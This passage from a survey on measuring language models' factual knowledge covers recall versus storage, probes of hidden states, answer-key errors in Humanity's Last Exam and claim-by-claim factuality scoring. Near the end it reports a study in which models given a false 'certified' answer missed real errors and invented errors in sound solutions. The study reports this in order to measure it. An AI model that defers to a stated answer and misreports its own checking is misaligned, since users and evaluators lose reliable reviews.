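| Inference without encoding | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 98% and 95% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them (the paper's introduction gives the range as 25–33%). Thinking reduced these failures to 11% and 12%. In the Gemma family, increasing model size from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%, because the larger model could not reliably produce many of the facts it had gained.

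Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from the definitions, since a model needs at least one success out of two to encode a fact but four out of four to know it. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task, and the results were independent, it would encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even though the paragraph made no difference. Real results are not independent, so this example exaggerates the effect, but "not known" is best read as "failed at least one of four questions".

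The results for GPT-5 show how much the strict rule matters. Of the facts it had encoded, it passed both direct questions on 83%, both reverse questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. It failed at least one direct question on about 17% of these facts, even though direct questions run in the same direction as the source text. Roughly half of its failures were on reverse questions alone.

In Gemini 3 Pro, rare and well-known facts also differed more in recall than in encoding. Calderon and colleagues used page views as a rough measure of how well known a fact is. The model had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group and 84.6% in the second, a gap of 21 points. Smaller models also had large gaps in encoding between rare and well-known facts.

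Earlier researchers called models' difficulty with reverse questions the *reversal curse*, and one explanation was that models store a fact in one direction only. The multiple-choice results are evidence against this, because a model that cannot produce the band's name can often pick it from four options. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four.

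Wording mattered far less. In 104 comparisons between the two wordings of a question, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference. At least for facts of this kind, an evaluator with a small budget should therefore drop the second wording before dropping the reverse question.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking before answering helped models a great deal, even on questions that take no calculation, such as naming a band's bassist. By thinking, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall otherwise. They recovered only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded, which suggests that thinking mostly brings out stored facts. It helped most where recall without thinking was weakest. It added 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 to its recall of popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's gap between direct and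 reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Models trained to think became more consistently correct when they did so. Calderon and colleagues considered whether thinking might simply make answers more varied, so that more of them were right by luck, but extra variety would not explain the greater consistency. The Gemma models, which had no such training, became less consistent when prompted to reason step by step.

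To look for the cause, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the thinking text of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler still raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so some of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Beyond a certain length, more filler made the results worse.

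Filler never helped as much as real thinking, so the content of the thinking matters too. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had written down while thinking, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of thinking. A model asked about festuclavine might similarly write down what it has stored about ergot alkaloids and then name the mould.

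But the model can also make up these related facts. Gekhman and colleagues checked them with a search-enabled model and found that false statements in the thinking text made a wrong final answer more likely. The thinking text also makes it harder to tell whether the model recalled the answer or inferred it. Calderon and colleagues favour recall as the explanation because their questions do not require several steps, but a model could still use several steps to answer them. They concede that when a model lacks a fact, it may also lack the premises needed to infer it.

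Recall failures also depend on how developers train a model to think. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that, by default, the models do not reason as well as they can when recalling facts. Further training improved their recall, so the 11–12% that remained inaccessible in WikiProfile is not a fixed limit.

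### Storage or a good guess

Completing a passage is evidence of storage only if the passage doesn't give the answer away. Calderon and colleagues had a model pick out words that the preceding text did not make obvious, and further automated checks removed almost two-thirds of the 33,709 candidates. A bassist's name, for example, is hard to guess from the names of the other band members. Gemma 3 1B had encoded only 14% of the facts, so the answers cannot have been obvious from the passages alone.

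A higher pass mark cannot rule out the possibility that a larger model is a better guesser. Encoding stayed close to saturation in the leading models even when they had to answer correctly nearly every time. That excludes lucky draws, but not fixed habits like BioGPT's, which produce the same answer all eight times.

A better control would use passages about events after the model's training ended. The model cannot have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often guessing works. If it completed 10% of these passages and 95% of the older ones correctly, and both sets were equally easy to guess, it would have stored about 94% of the older facts, so correcting for guessing would barely change the result.

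The missing answer may be easier to infer from scientific passages. For example, only a few ergot alkaloids could plausibly fill the blank in a sentence about how *A. fumigatus* makes fumigaclavine C. A model that has stored the pathway from papers on other fungi could choose festuclavine without having stored anything about *A. fumigatus*, and the test would still count the fact as encoded. Removing the name of the fungus from the passage, as Sung and colleagues did with the subjects of their passages, would help to detect such inferences.

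### From Wikipedia to specialist science

The 95–98% figure probably doesn't apply to specialist science. Even the least-viewed pages in WikiProfile are on Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour when choosing training text, whereas many facts about natural products appear in only one or two papers. Calderon and colleagues also warn that their findings may not generalise.

*Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) tested rarer facts by turning triples from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology, into questions. For about four-fifths of the triples in the test set, the subject and object appeared together in fewer than ten documents in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. BioMedLM, a model trained mostly on PubMed text, was 23% less accurate, in relative terms, on these triples than on those found in at least 1,000 documents.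 All the models tested were small and from 2024 or earlier. The test also cannot show whether the rare facts were missing from the models or stored but hard to recall.

Yi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to relations with several correct objects. Hypertension, for example, is associated with heart disease, stroke and kidney disease. But they count an answer as correct only if it matches the object of the triple being tested, so "stroke" is marked wrong when the object is "heart disease". The accuracy scores may therefore understate what is stored in the model.

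WikiProfile avoids this problem by discarding any fact for which one of the questions has more than one correct answer. This and other checks reduced 5,000 candidate facts to about 2,200. In natural-product chemistry, where many compounds come from several organisms, the same rule could remove most facts, and the remaining ones would not be typical of the field.

A scientific version is still feasible, using passages from the abstracts of the papers that LOTUS cites. Running all of WikiProfile on a leading model costs about $500. The expert would mainly spend time checking the questions. Calderon and colleagues reviewed 237 facts on which the leading models had all failed at least one question, and discarded 43. At five minutes per fact, a specialist would need about 20 hours for a similar review, and the same questions could be used to test every model.

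That review covers only the facts on which the models' answers differ from the answer key. If a mistake in a paper got into both the key and the models' training text, the models' answers would match the key and the mistake would go unreviewed. An expert would have to check a random sample of the matching answers to find such mistakes.

### Reading the model's internal states

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for stored facts in the *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a model computes to produce its next word. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors.

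Researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model for each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can be the probability that the model writes the answer, the probability that it replies "correct" when asked to check the answer, or the output of a *probe*, a small classifier trained to tell from the model's hidden states whether an answer is right. If the probe ranks the pairs better than any score based on the model's output, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

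One question was which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. Pairing each of the two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them ranked the correct one higher in three pairs, and using the model's own check did so in five. Using the probe did so in all eight, even though the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

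Across the three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on output. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it.

This stored knowledge is hard to turn into better answers. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the samples. A probe might be more useful for ranking a list of candidate fungi that a curator already has for a compound, because the model would not have to come up with the right name.

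Meng and colleagues had already done something similar with biomedical facts. They briefly trained each model to match the first half of a sentence with its second half, using 10,000 sentences from biomedical abstracts. They then ranked the names in UMLS by how close their internal representations were to that of the query. With BlueBERT, an early biomedical model, a correct answer was among the top ten 19.9% of the time, compared with 1.4% for an older way of ranking the same names. Other models scored higher, up to 30%, but Meng and colleagues don't report the older method's scores for those models, so the BlueBERT comparison is a fairer measure of the improvement.

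### Could the probe have learned the facts itself?

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it might learn facts from them that are then wrongly attributed to the model. To guard against this, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on different questions from those in the test. For marriages, they also ensured that no person named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. They chose relations with many possible answers, so that giving the most common one would rarely be correct. Doubling the number of training questions from 1,000 to 2,000 made little difference, which also suggests that the probe was not learning facts from its training questions.

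They also trained the probe mainly on questions that the model could answer, pairing the right answer with a wrong one that the model had produced on another try. Otherwise the probe might have learned to recognise questions that are easy for the model instead of telling right answers from wrong ones. Meng and colleagues were similarly concerned that their 10,000 sentences might have taught the models new facts, but they got similar results with ten random samples and even with sentences from Wikipedia.

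These replies are convincing for marriages, because knowing who married one author doesn't help predict who married another. They would be weaker for many scientific properties. Melting points tend to rise with the length of a carbon chain, and related fungi often make related alkaloids. A probe trained on some members of a family could predict the values for the others from the names alone, even if the model had never stored them. An evaluator would need to keep whole families of compounds out of the training set and compare the probe with an equally simple classifier given only the names or structures. Only the probe's accuracy beyond that classifier's would be evidence about the model.

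A smaller concern is that the probe might have responded partly to where an answer came from. The correct answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model. Adding correct answers to other questions as decoys would test this, since they come from the same database but are wrong for the question being asked.

### Where the two kinds of evidence agree

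Internal and behavioural tests both indicate that models store facts that their plain answers do not reveal. In both, models are also better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. In *Inside-Out*, ranking answers by the model's own check of each one always worked better than ranking them by its probability of writing them. Similarly, WikiProfile's reverse questions were no longer harder once the models had options to choose from.

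Both studies also found that small models do lack many facts. For 56% of the questions in *Inside-Out*, 1,000 attempts produced no correct answer, and the probe ranked the correct answer first for only about one in six of these questions. Gemma 3 12B, which is slightly larger than the models in that study, had not encoded 35% of the WikiProfile facts.

The 40% gap in *Inside-Out* cannot be compared with the 26–34% in WikiProfile, because the first is a relative difference between ranking scores and the second is a share of facts. The studies also used different facts and models. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the model would recall in the right context. To test this, researchers could take the answers that a probe ranks first but the model never writes, and check whether the model gives them when shown the source passage. If it usually did,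 evaluators could rely on behavioural tests, which also work on commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. Otherwise, the probe would be either detecting facts that the model does not produce even when shown the original wording, or responding to something other than the fact.

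## Exams written by experts, and the errors in their answer keys

WikiProfile and similar tests take their facts from existing texts and databases. For an exam, specialists instead write difficult short-answer questions and the answer key. An inexpensive grader can compare each model's final answers with the key.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best-known exam of this kind, has 2,500 public questions and offered $500,000 in prizes. One oncologist's verdict can cost $42. At that price, expert grading of 2,500 answers would cost $105,000 per model, so the prize money would cover fewer than five models. But an expert grader can notice that a question is ambiguous or that the answer key is wrong. An automatic grader usually can't, so a mistake in the key affects every model's score.

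### GPQA and SciKnowEval

In 2023, David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the subject wrote the questions, and others with the same background tried to answer them. These experts got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

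The gap between the two groups is evidence that a search engine does not enable clever outsiders to answer as well as specialists. Even after discounting the experts' clear mistakes, their answers differed from the key on about a quarter of the questions, and the key may have been wrong in some of those cases.

GPQA no longer separates the leading models. In late 2025, on a subset of 198 questions that had passed stricter checks, Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI reported 92.4% for GPT-5.2, a difference of one question. MMLU, an older exam covering many academic subjects, stopped separating the leading models earlier, and they now score above 90% on it.

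Feng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *SciKnowEval*, tried to separate remembering science from using it. Their 70,203 questions cover biology, chemistry, physics and materials science at five levels:

- *Memory*, such as identifying a property of a protein.
- *Comprehension*, such as extracting the relation between a gene and a disease from a text.
- *Reasoning*, such as predicting whether a protein is soluble.
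- *Discernment*, such as recognising a toxic protein or an unsafe laboratory practice.
- *Application*, such as designing a protein or an experimental protocol.

More than half of the questions are at the memory level. The levels describe what a task is meant to require, which may differ from how a model solves it. A model could infer a protein's property from its family instead of recalling it, or recall a protein's solubility instead of predicting it. Three-quarters of the questions are multiple-choice, and models are better at recognising a fact than at producing it.

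Experts played a much smaller part in SciKnowEval than in GPQA. Language models wrote many of the questions from papers and textbooks and reworded others from existing exams, and the rest came from database entries put into templates. Two experts checked about 5% of the questions written from literature. A model then summarised the faults they found and searched the whole dataset for similar ones. A 5% sample of the 14,862 questions from the biology literature is about 740 questions, so this saves a great deal of expert time. But the method extends the experts' judgement only to the kinds of fault that appeared in their sample.

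Feng and colleagues tested 26 models, all from 2024 or earlier, and ranked them within each task because the tasks use different measures. Proprietary models did best overall, and the models had the most room for improvement in reasoning and application. The rankings are now out of date, but the division into levels is still useful for planning a test.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

HLE's organisers wanted questions that the best models could not answer. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly researchers, professors and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions with a short answer or at least five options. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which the organisers at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published with the contributors, the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with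 an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, biology and medicine 11%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%.

Before submitting a question, each contributor had to test it on several leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then commented on the questions and scored them, which reduced the pool to about 6,000. Organisers and expert reviewers chose the public questions from this pool, along with a private set for detecting models that had learned the public answers.

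The reviewers mainly checked whether a question followed the guidelines. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the exam, they didn't have to verify the answer if doing so would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers invited the public to report errors. They also removed questions that a model could answer only with web search, if the answer was easy to find.

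An early reasoning model, o3-mini, grades the answers. Its instructions are to check only whether the answer matches the key and not to argue for any other answer. This makes the grading cheap and consistent, but the grader will follow the key even when the key is wrong.

The first models scored close to zero, partly because the organisers had used some of them to select the questions. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8.0%. GPT-5 later reached 25.3%, and by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text-only questions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each solve 79 of the exam's physics questions, and 65% of their answers were correct. That figure is not comparable with the whole-exam scores, because the researchers had already corrected wrong answers in the key and dropped unusable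 questions.

### Facts and reasoning in the same score

A model's HLE score is a single percentage that covers both questions that mostly test recall of a fact and questions that can be answered by reasoning. For example, one question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. A chemistry question asks for the types of three successive steps in a reaction, which a chemist could work out from general rules.

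Even within physics, some questions test recall and others test reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues searched 144 text-only physics questions with short answers for those that required several steps of physical reasoning. They kept 99. The rest, almost a third, tested recall or needed too little reasoning for their purpose.

A right answer doesn't guarantee that the reasoning was sound either. Of the 154 correct solutions in their study, 24 contained a false step. The model might have remembered the answer, guessed it or made errors that cancelled out. A wrong answer may come from faulty reasoning, or from a fact the model doesn't know or didn't recall. To find out which, an evaluator could ask about each required fact separately and then repeat the original question with those facts supplied.

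HLE's rules also make it a poor measure of how much science a model has stored. The organisers removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, the ones most likely to appear in training text. They also accepted questions based on unpublished research, and a model cannot have stored a result it was never trained on. A model could therefore hold most of the published facts about fungal alkaloids and still do badly on HLE's chemistry questions.

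### How many answers in the key are wrong

In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, checked HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions against the literature. Using human review and AI analysis, it estimated that published evidence contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* points to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

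The organisers' estimates are lower. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and discussed disagreements with the question's author until they reached a consensus. After removing or revising the kinds of question that had caused trouble, they repeated the audit on a new sample and found a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public exam. Each sample had 200 questions according to the published paper, or 300 according to the preprint, so the margin of error is 4 or 5 points.

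For biology, chemistry and health, a separate review found a rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25% if the review had counted a question as disputed whenever one expert dissented. So the counting rule accounts for about 7 of the 11 points between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's, and the remaining 4 are close to FutureHouse's margin of error.

The organisers defend the stricter rule with cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that showed the answer was right. That is a good reason not to trust a single dissenter. But their procedure also lets the question's author defend the answer. The author has a stake in keeping the question and usually knows more about the subject than the auditors do, so could persuade them even when the answer is wrong.

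The organisers also say that some answers rest on a contributor's own experiments, so a literature search may not confirm them. Such an answer may be true, but nobody outside that laboratory can check it, which is a serious defect in an answer key. They argue more convincingly that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, and that outside reviewers sometimes rejected the key because they were looking for the best answer overall. For these questions, a published result that contradicts the key does not prove it wrong.

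### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the written solution. Several models then tried each question eight times to test whether they could reproduce the answer. After these checks, a second group of experts accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to questions that seemed repairable, and a final panel approved 1,143 revised versions. The other 689 remain uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them.

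Many revisions corrected only the written solution, which isn't used in grading, so these numbers don't mean that only 27% of HLE was usable. The table gives percentage accuracy on the text-only questions. "Changed questions" are those where the researchers altered the question or its answer.

| Model | Original exam | Verified exam | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
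| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7–10 points on the whole exam and 30–40 points on the changed questions, although DeepSeek's overall gain in the table is 11.5 points. The order of the models stayed the same, so using the faulty key would have made little difference to choosing the best model. Some gaps shrank, though. GPT-5.2 was 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro before the repairs and 5 points behind afterwards. The faulty key would also have made estimates of the share of questions a model can answer about 8–12 points too low.

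The gains also give an estimate of how much of the exam changed. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 points on the changed questions, so about 26% of the questions changed, assuming its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. Some changes only fixed notation in the question, so the share of wrong answers in the answer key must be lower than the share of changed questions.

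The gains are somewhat circular, because models helped propose the repairs and experts saw those proposals before making the final decision. If the experts sometimes accepted a plausible but wrong answer from a model, similar models would score higher on that question. The higher scores are consistent with a better key, but they don't prove that the key is better. Specialists who had not seen any model's answer could check a random sample of the revisions.

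### Biology, chemistry and physics

The breakdown by subject covers only the 1,832 questions that Zhai and colleagues did not accept unchanged. In biology and medicine, more than 92% of these questions were well posed, but only 58.6% of the answers were valid and 38.2% were invalid. Almost all of the faulty answers were incorrect rather than incomplete or ambiguous. In one case, the original answer was that damage to the reticular formation, a diffuse network in the brainstem, had caused a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The corrected answer is damage to the midbrain, where that nerve originates.

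If biology had a proportional share of the 668 accepted questions, the 38.2% would correspond to about 28% of all biology and medicine questions. That is close to FutureHouse's estimate, but the assumption may be wrong, because questions in some subjects could have passed the first stage more easily than those in others.

Chemistry had different problems, with only 73.3% of the questions outside the accepted set well posed and 67.3% of the answers valid. Faulty notation was the most common defect in the questions, which makes sense because one wrong symbol can turn one compound into another. In one question, the molecular masses were wrong, so the protein and its lipids could not add up to the stated total. Such a question has no right answer, so changing the answer key would not fix it.

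In physics, Zhai and colleagues left about two-thirds of the answers outside the accepted set undecided. Yeadon and colleagues, who had physicists available, reviewed 99 answers and found 16 incorrect or physically impossible. With so few answers, the true error rate could be from about 10% to 25%.

Of the 90 questions meant for the main study, the researchers kept 14 with corrected answers and dropped 11 others that were ill-posed or had several defensible answers. At least 25 therefore could not be graded fairly as published. One of these questions, about metal fatigue, required the solver to assume a maximum number of loading cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that used it would be marked wrong.

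### Why hard exams collect wrong keys

HLE's answer key has errors in 15–30% of its answers, even though most of the contributors were qualified to write their questions. This is partly because HLE only accepted questions on which the models' answers didn't match the key. A mismatch can occur because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and the filter keeps both kinds of question.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them, or 5%, have wrong keys. If the models can answer 80% of the other 950, the filter removes 760 of those and keeps 190. On the 50 with wrong keys, a model matches the key only if it makes the same mistake as the question's author. If that happens on two questions, the filter removes them and keeps 48. The exam then has 238 questions, and about 20% of them have wrong keys.

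In general, if *w* is the share of wrong keys among the submissions, *a* is the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly and *m* is the share of wrong keys that they happen to match, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

*w*(1 − *m*) / [*w*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)]

This problem gets worse as models improve. If the models could answer 95% of the sound questions in the example, about half of the surviving questions would have wrong keys.

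HLE's filter let through about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%. If nearly all the attempts with wrong keys passed, an error rate of only 3% before the filter would have become about 16% after it. This calculation is rough, because the 70,000 may include several attempts at the same question and later reviews removed some errors. But it shows that many keys could be wrong even if the contributors were careful. To catch these errors, the reviewers would have had to check the remaining answers much more thoroughly than the original error rate seemed to justify, and under their guidelines they didn't have to do so when a solution took more than five minutes to verify.

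The results from HLE-Verified fit this explanation. A question with a wrong key can pass the filter even if it is easy, so the repaired questions should be easier than the rest. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 got 52% of these questions right, compared with about 40% of the unchanged ones. Grok 4.1 got 43% and about 24%. But repairs biased towards the models' answers would produce the same pattern, so this is only modest support.

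Errors in an answer key also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 15% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 85%. A score well above that would suggest that the model had learned the key, including its errors.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, even if nobody filters the questions again. Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions, the key is wrong on 150 of them, and a model answers 90% of the other 850 correctly. The grader will mark 85 answers wrong because of the model's mistakes, and up to 150 more because of errors in the key. An expert who reviewed the answers marked wrong would mostly find errors in the key.

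### Using models to find wrong keys

When strong models consistently give a different answer from the key, the key is worth checking. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this approach on 73 multiple-choice questions from three statistics exams, with answers from 15 models. They reviewed every question on which at most one model matched the key, and confirmed two errors in the key, both in a high-school exam from 2011. One of the wrong answers had two sampling methods in the wrong order.

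The other questions they reviewed were hard, depended on an image, or referred to the result of an earlier question that the models had not received. Questions in the last group had correct answers in the key, but were impossible to answer without the earlier question. Reviewing questions with low success rates therefore reveals defects in how a test is run as well as errors in its key.

Whether the models choose the same alternative is a more specific signal. If 15 models all choose answers other than the key but scatter across the options, the question may just be hard, but if 13 of them choose the same option, either the key is wrong or they are making the same mistake. Suppose that most models choose the same alternative on 70% of the questions with wrong keys and 5% of those with right ones. On an exam of 1,000 questions with 150 wrong keys, an expert who reviewed only the questions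 flagged this way would read about 148 and find 105 of the errors. Correcting them would reduce the share of wrong keys from 15% to 4.5%, with about 15% of the work of a full review.

The models' stated confidence may also help identify faulty questions. Zhai and colleagues measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy on the changed questions. For GPT-5.2, this error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs, which means the model had often been confident in answers that the original key marked wrong. When the researchers repaired questions with faulty wording, the models' confidence rose by 2–11 points on average, which is probably too little to identify individual questions.

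The models should answer before they see the key, because a model that has seen a wrong key is likely to find fault with correct work instead of with the key. Yeadon and colleagues asked seven models to find errors in written physics solutions. The share of faulty solutions that the models flagged was 66 percentage points lower when the researchers presented the solution's own wrong conclusion as the certified answer than when they supplied the true answer. When they attached a false answer to a sound solution, the share flagged rose by 58 points, and the models usually claimed to have found the error in the middle of the reasoning.

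Reviewing only the questions where models disagree with the key misses any error the models share with it. As with WikiProfile, finding those errors requires checking a random sample of the answers that match. HLE is partly protected because its filter removed questions on which the early models agreed with the question's author. A test built from a database without such a filter lacks this protection.

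Errors that models share can also make a correct answer key look wrong. If most of the literature repeats an outdated claim and the question's author knows the recent correction, the models may all give the same wrong answer. Resolving this takes only some expert time if the reviewer checks the evidence independently, but a reviewer who treats agreement as proof will remove a correct answer from the key. To guard against this, Zhai and colleagues used agreement only as a reason to recheck the key and left the decision to experts.

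Adding more models doesn't necessarily help, because the answers of models trained on much of the same text are not independent. Six of the 15 models in McGee and colleagues' study came from OpenAI. Explanations from the same developer's models were slightly more similar in vocabulary than those from different developers' models, but that is weak evidence about whether they make the same mistakes.

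## Long answers checked claim by claim

Evaluators usually split a long answer into *atomic claims*, single statements that someone can check separately, and judge each one. They do this because a paragraph about a compound, unlike a short exam answer, can't be compared with one entry in an answer key. The paragraph can contain 20 statements, some true and some false, and many different paragraphs would be acceptable.

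Three tools made this the standard method. FActScore (2023) splits biographies into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) also handles other subjects. It rewrites claims whose meaning depends on the surrounding text, discards irrelevant ones and searches the web for evidence. VeriScore (2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle, and reads neighbouring sentences as it does so. Its developers argued that SAFE's relevance check threw out many claims worth verifying, according to Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*

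Later tools mostly fix individual steps. According to *TriQua* (2026), Molecular Facts and DnDScore are among the tools that restore missing context to each claim after the answer is split. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FaStFact skips the search when the checking model is already confident, and otherwise uses long passages instead of search snippets. None of these has replaced the original tools, and researchers were still using VeriScore as their main measure in 2026.

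### From a paragraph to a score

Here is a description written for illustration: "Festuclavine is an ergot alkaloid. The mould *Aspergillus fumigatus* produces it. It is a precursor of fumigaclavine C. Chemists first described it in 1950. It is one of nature's most remarkable molecules." The year is invented, but we will assume it is correct.

A model first splits the text into five claims and replaces each "it" with "festuclavine", so that every claim makes sense alone. It then drops the last one, because no evidence could settle which molecules are remarkable. For each of the other four, the tool retrieves evidence, and a model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. If *S* of the *T* claims have support, the answer's precision is

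*P* = *S* / *T*

An answer with only one true sentence would get perfect precision (*P*), so SAFE and VeriScore also compute a rough recall, *R* = min(1, *S*/*K*). Here *S* is the number of supported claims, and *K* is the number of facts a full answer should contain, often set to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers. The final score, F1@K, is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

With *K* set to 4, the description scores 1. If the model writes 1970 instead of 1950, three of the four claims have support, so *P*, *R* and the final score are all 0.75. If it gets the year right but names *Streptomyces* as the producer, the score is also 0.75. The wrong year would harm few readers, but the wrong producer would lead a chemist who wanted to obtain the compound to grow the wrong organism.

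The score also depends on how the answer is phrased. If the description had said that *Streptomyces* "produces festuclavine and converts it into fumigaclavine C", splitting it into claims would have put the wrong organism in two of them, and one mistake would have counted twice.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured how badly standard scores miss important errors. They took model answers to 6,733 questions and had another model falsify or remove the most important piece of information in each. FActScore fell by only about 5–7% when that information was wrong and hardly changed when it was missing. The answers contained 22 to 29 claims on average, so a single claim could move the score by only 3–5%.

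Their alternative, VITAL, has a model label each claim as vital, okay or less important for the question, and computes precision on the vital claims alone. If the question is which organism makes festuclavine, naming *Streptomyces* scores 0 and a wrong discovery year doesn't affect the score. If the question is when chemists discovered it, the reverse is true. Open-ended requests such as "describe festuclavine" are harder to score this way because the answers had about 11 vital claims on average, so one error again has little effect. VITAL therefore also flags any answer with at least one unsupported vital claim.

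### How much the score depends on the checker

Amatya and colleagues retrained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five published methods for making models more factual. Changing how they scored the answers affected the results more than any of the methods did. When they scored the same answers twice, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. Changing *K* shifted F1@K by more than 0.1. Discarding true but irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general factual requests.

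The source of evidence mattered most. Checking the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points, because the checker treats a true claim without evidence the same as a false one. The gap between studies is even larger. The original Llama model had a precision of 35% on biographies in this study, but only 8% in *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026), which used Wikipedia as its main source. The two studies covered different people, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Most claims in *Beyond Precision* were neither supported nor contradicted by the evidence, so an 8% score doesn't mean that 92% of the claims were false.

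Two of the researchers in the first study also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Its precision scores on this kind of text are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### Does training on science increase hallucination?

Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) applied these tools to scientific text in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* Developers often *fine-tune* a general model, that is, train it further on a narrower body of text, hoping to make it more reliable in that field. The researchers tested 18 models and compared seven that had been fine-tuned on scientific material with the general models they came from.

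The study used 2,500 concepts, 500 each from engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social sciences, and the humanities. Most came from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and the humanities concepts came from a philosophy encyclopedia. Each model wrote a 200-word paragraph about each concept from memory, then listed references for it.

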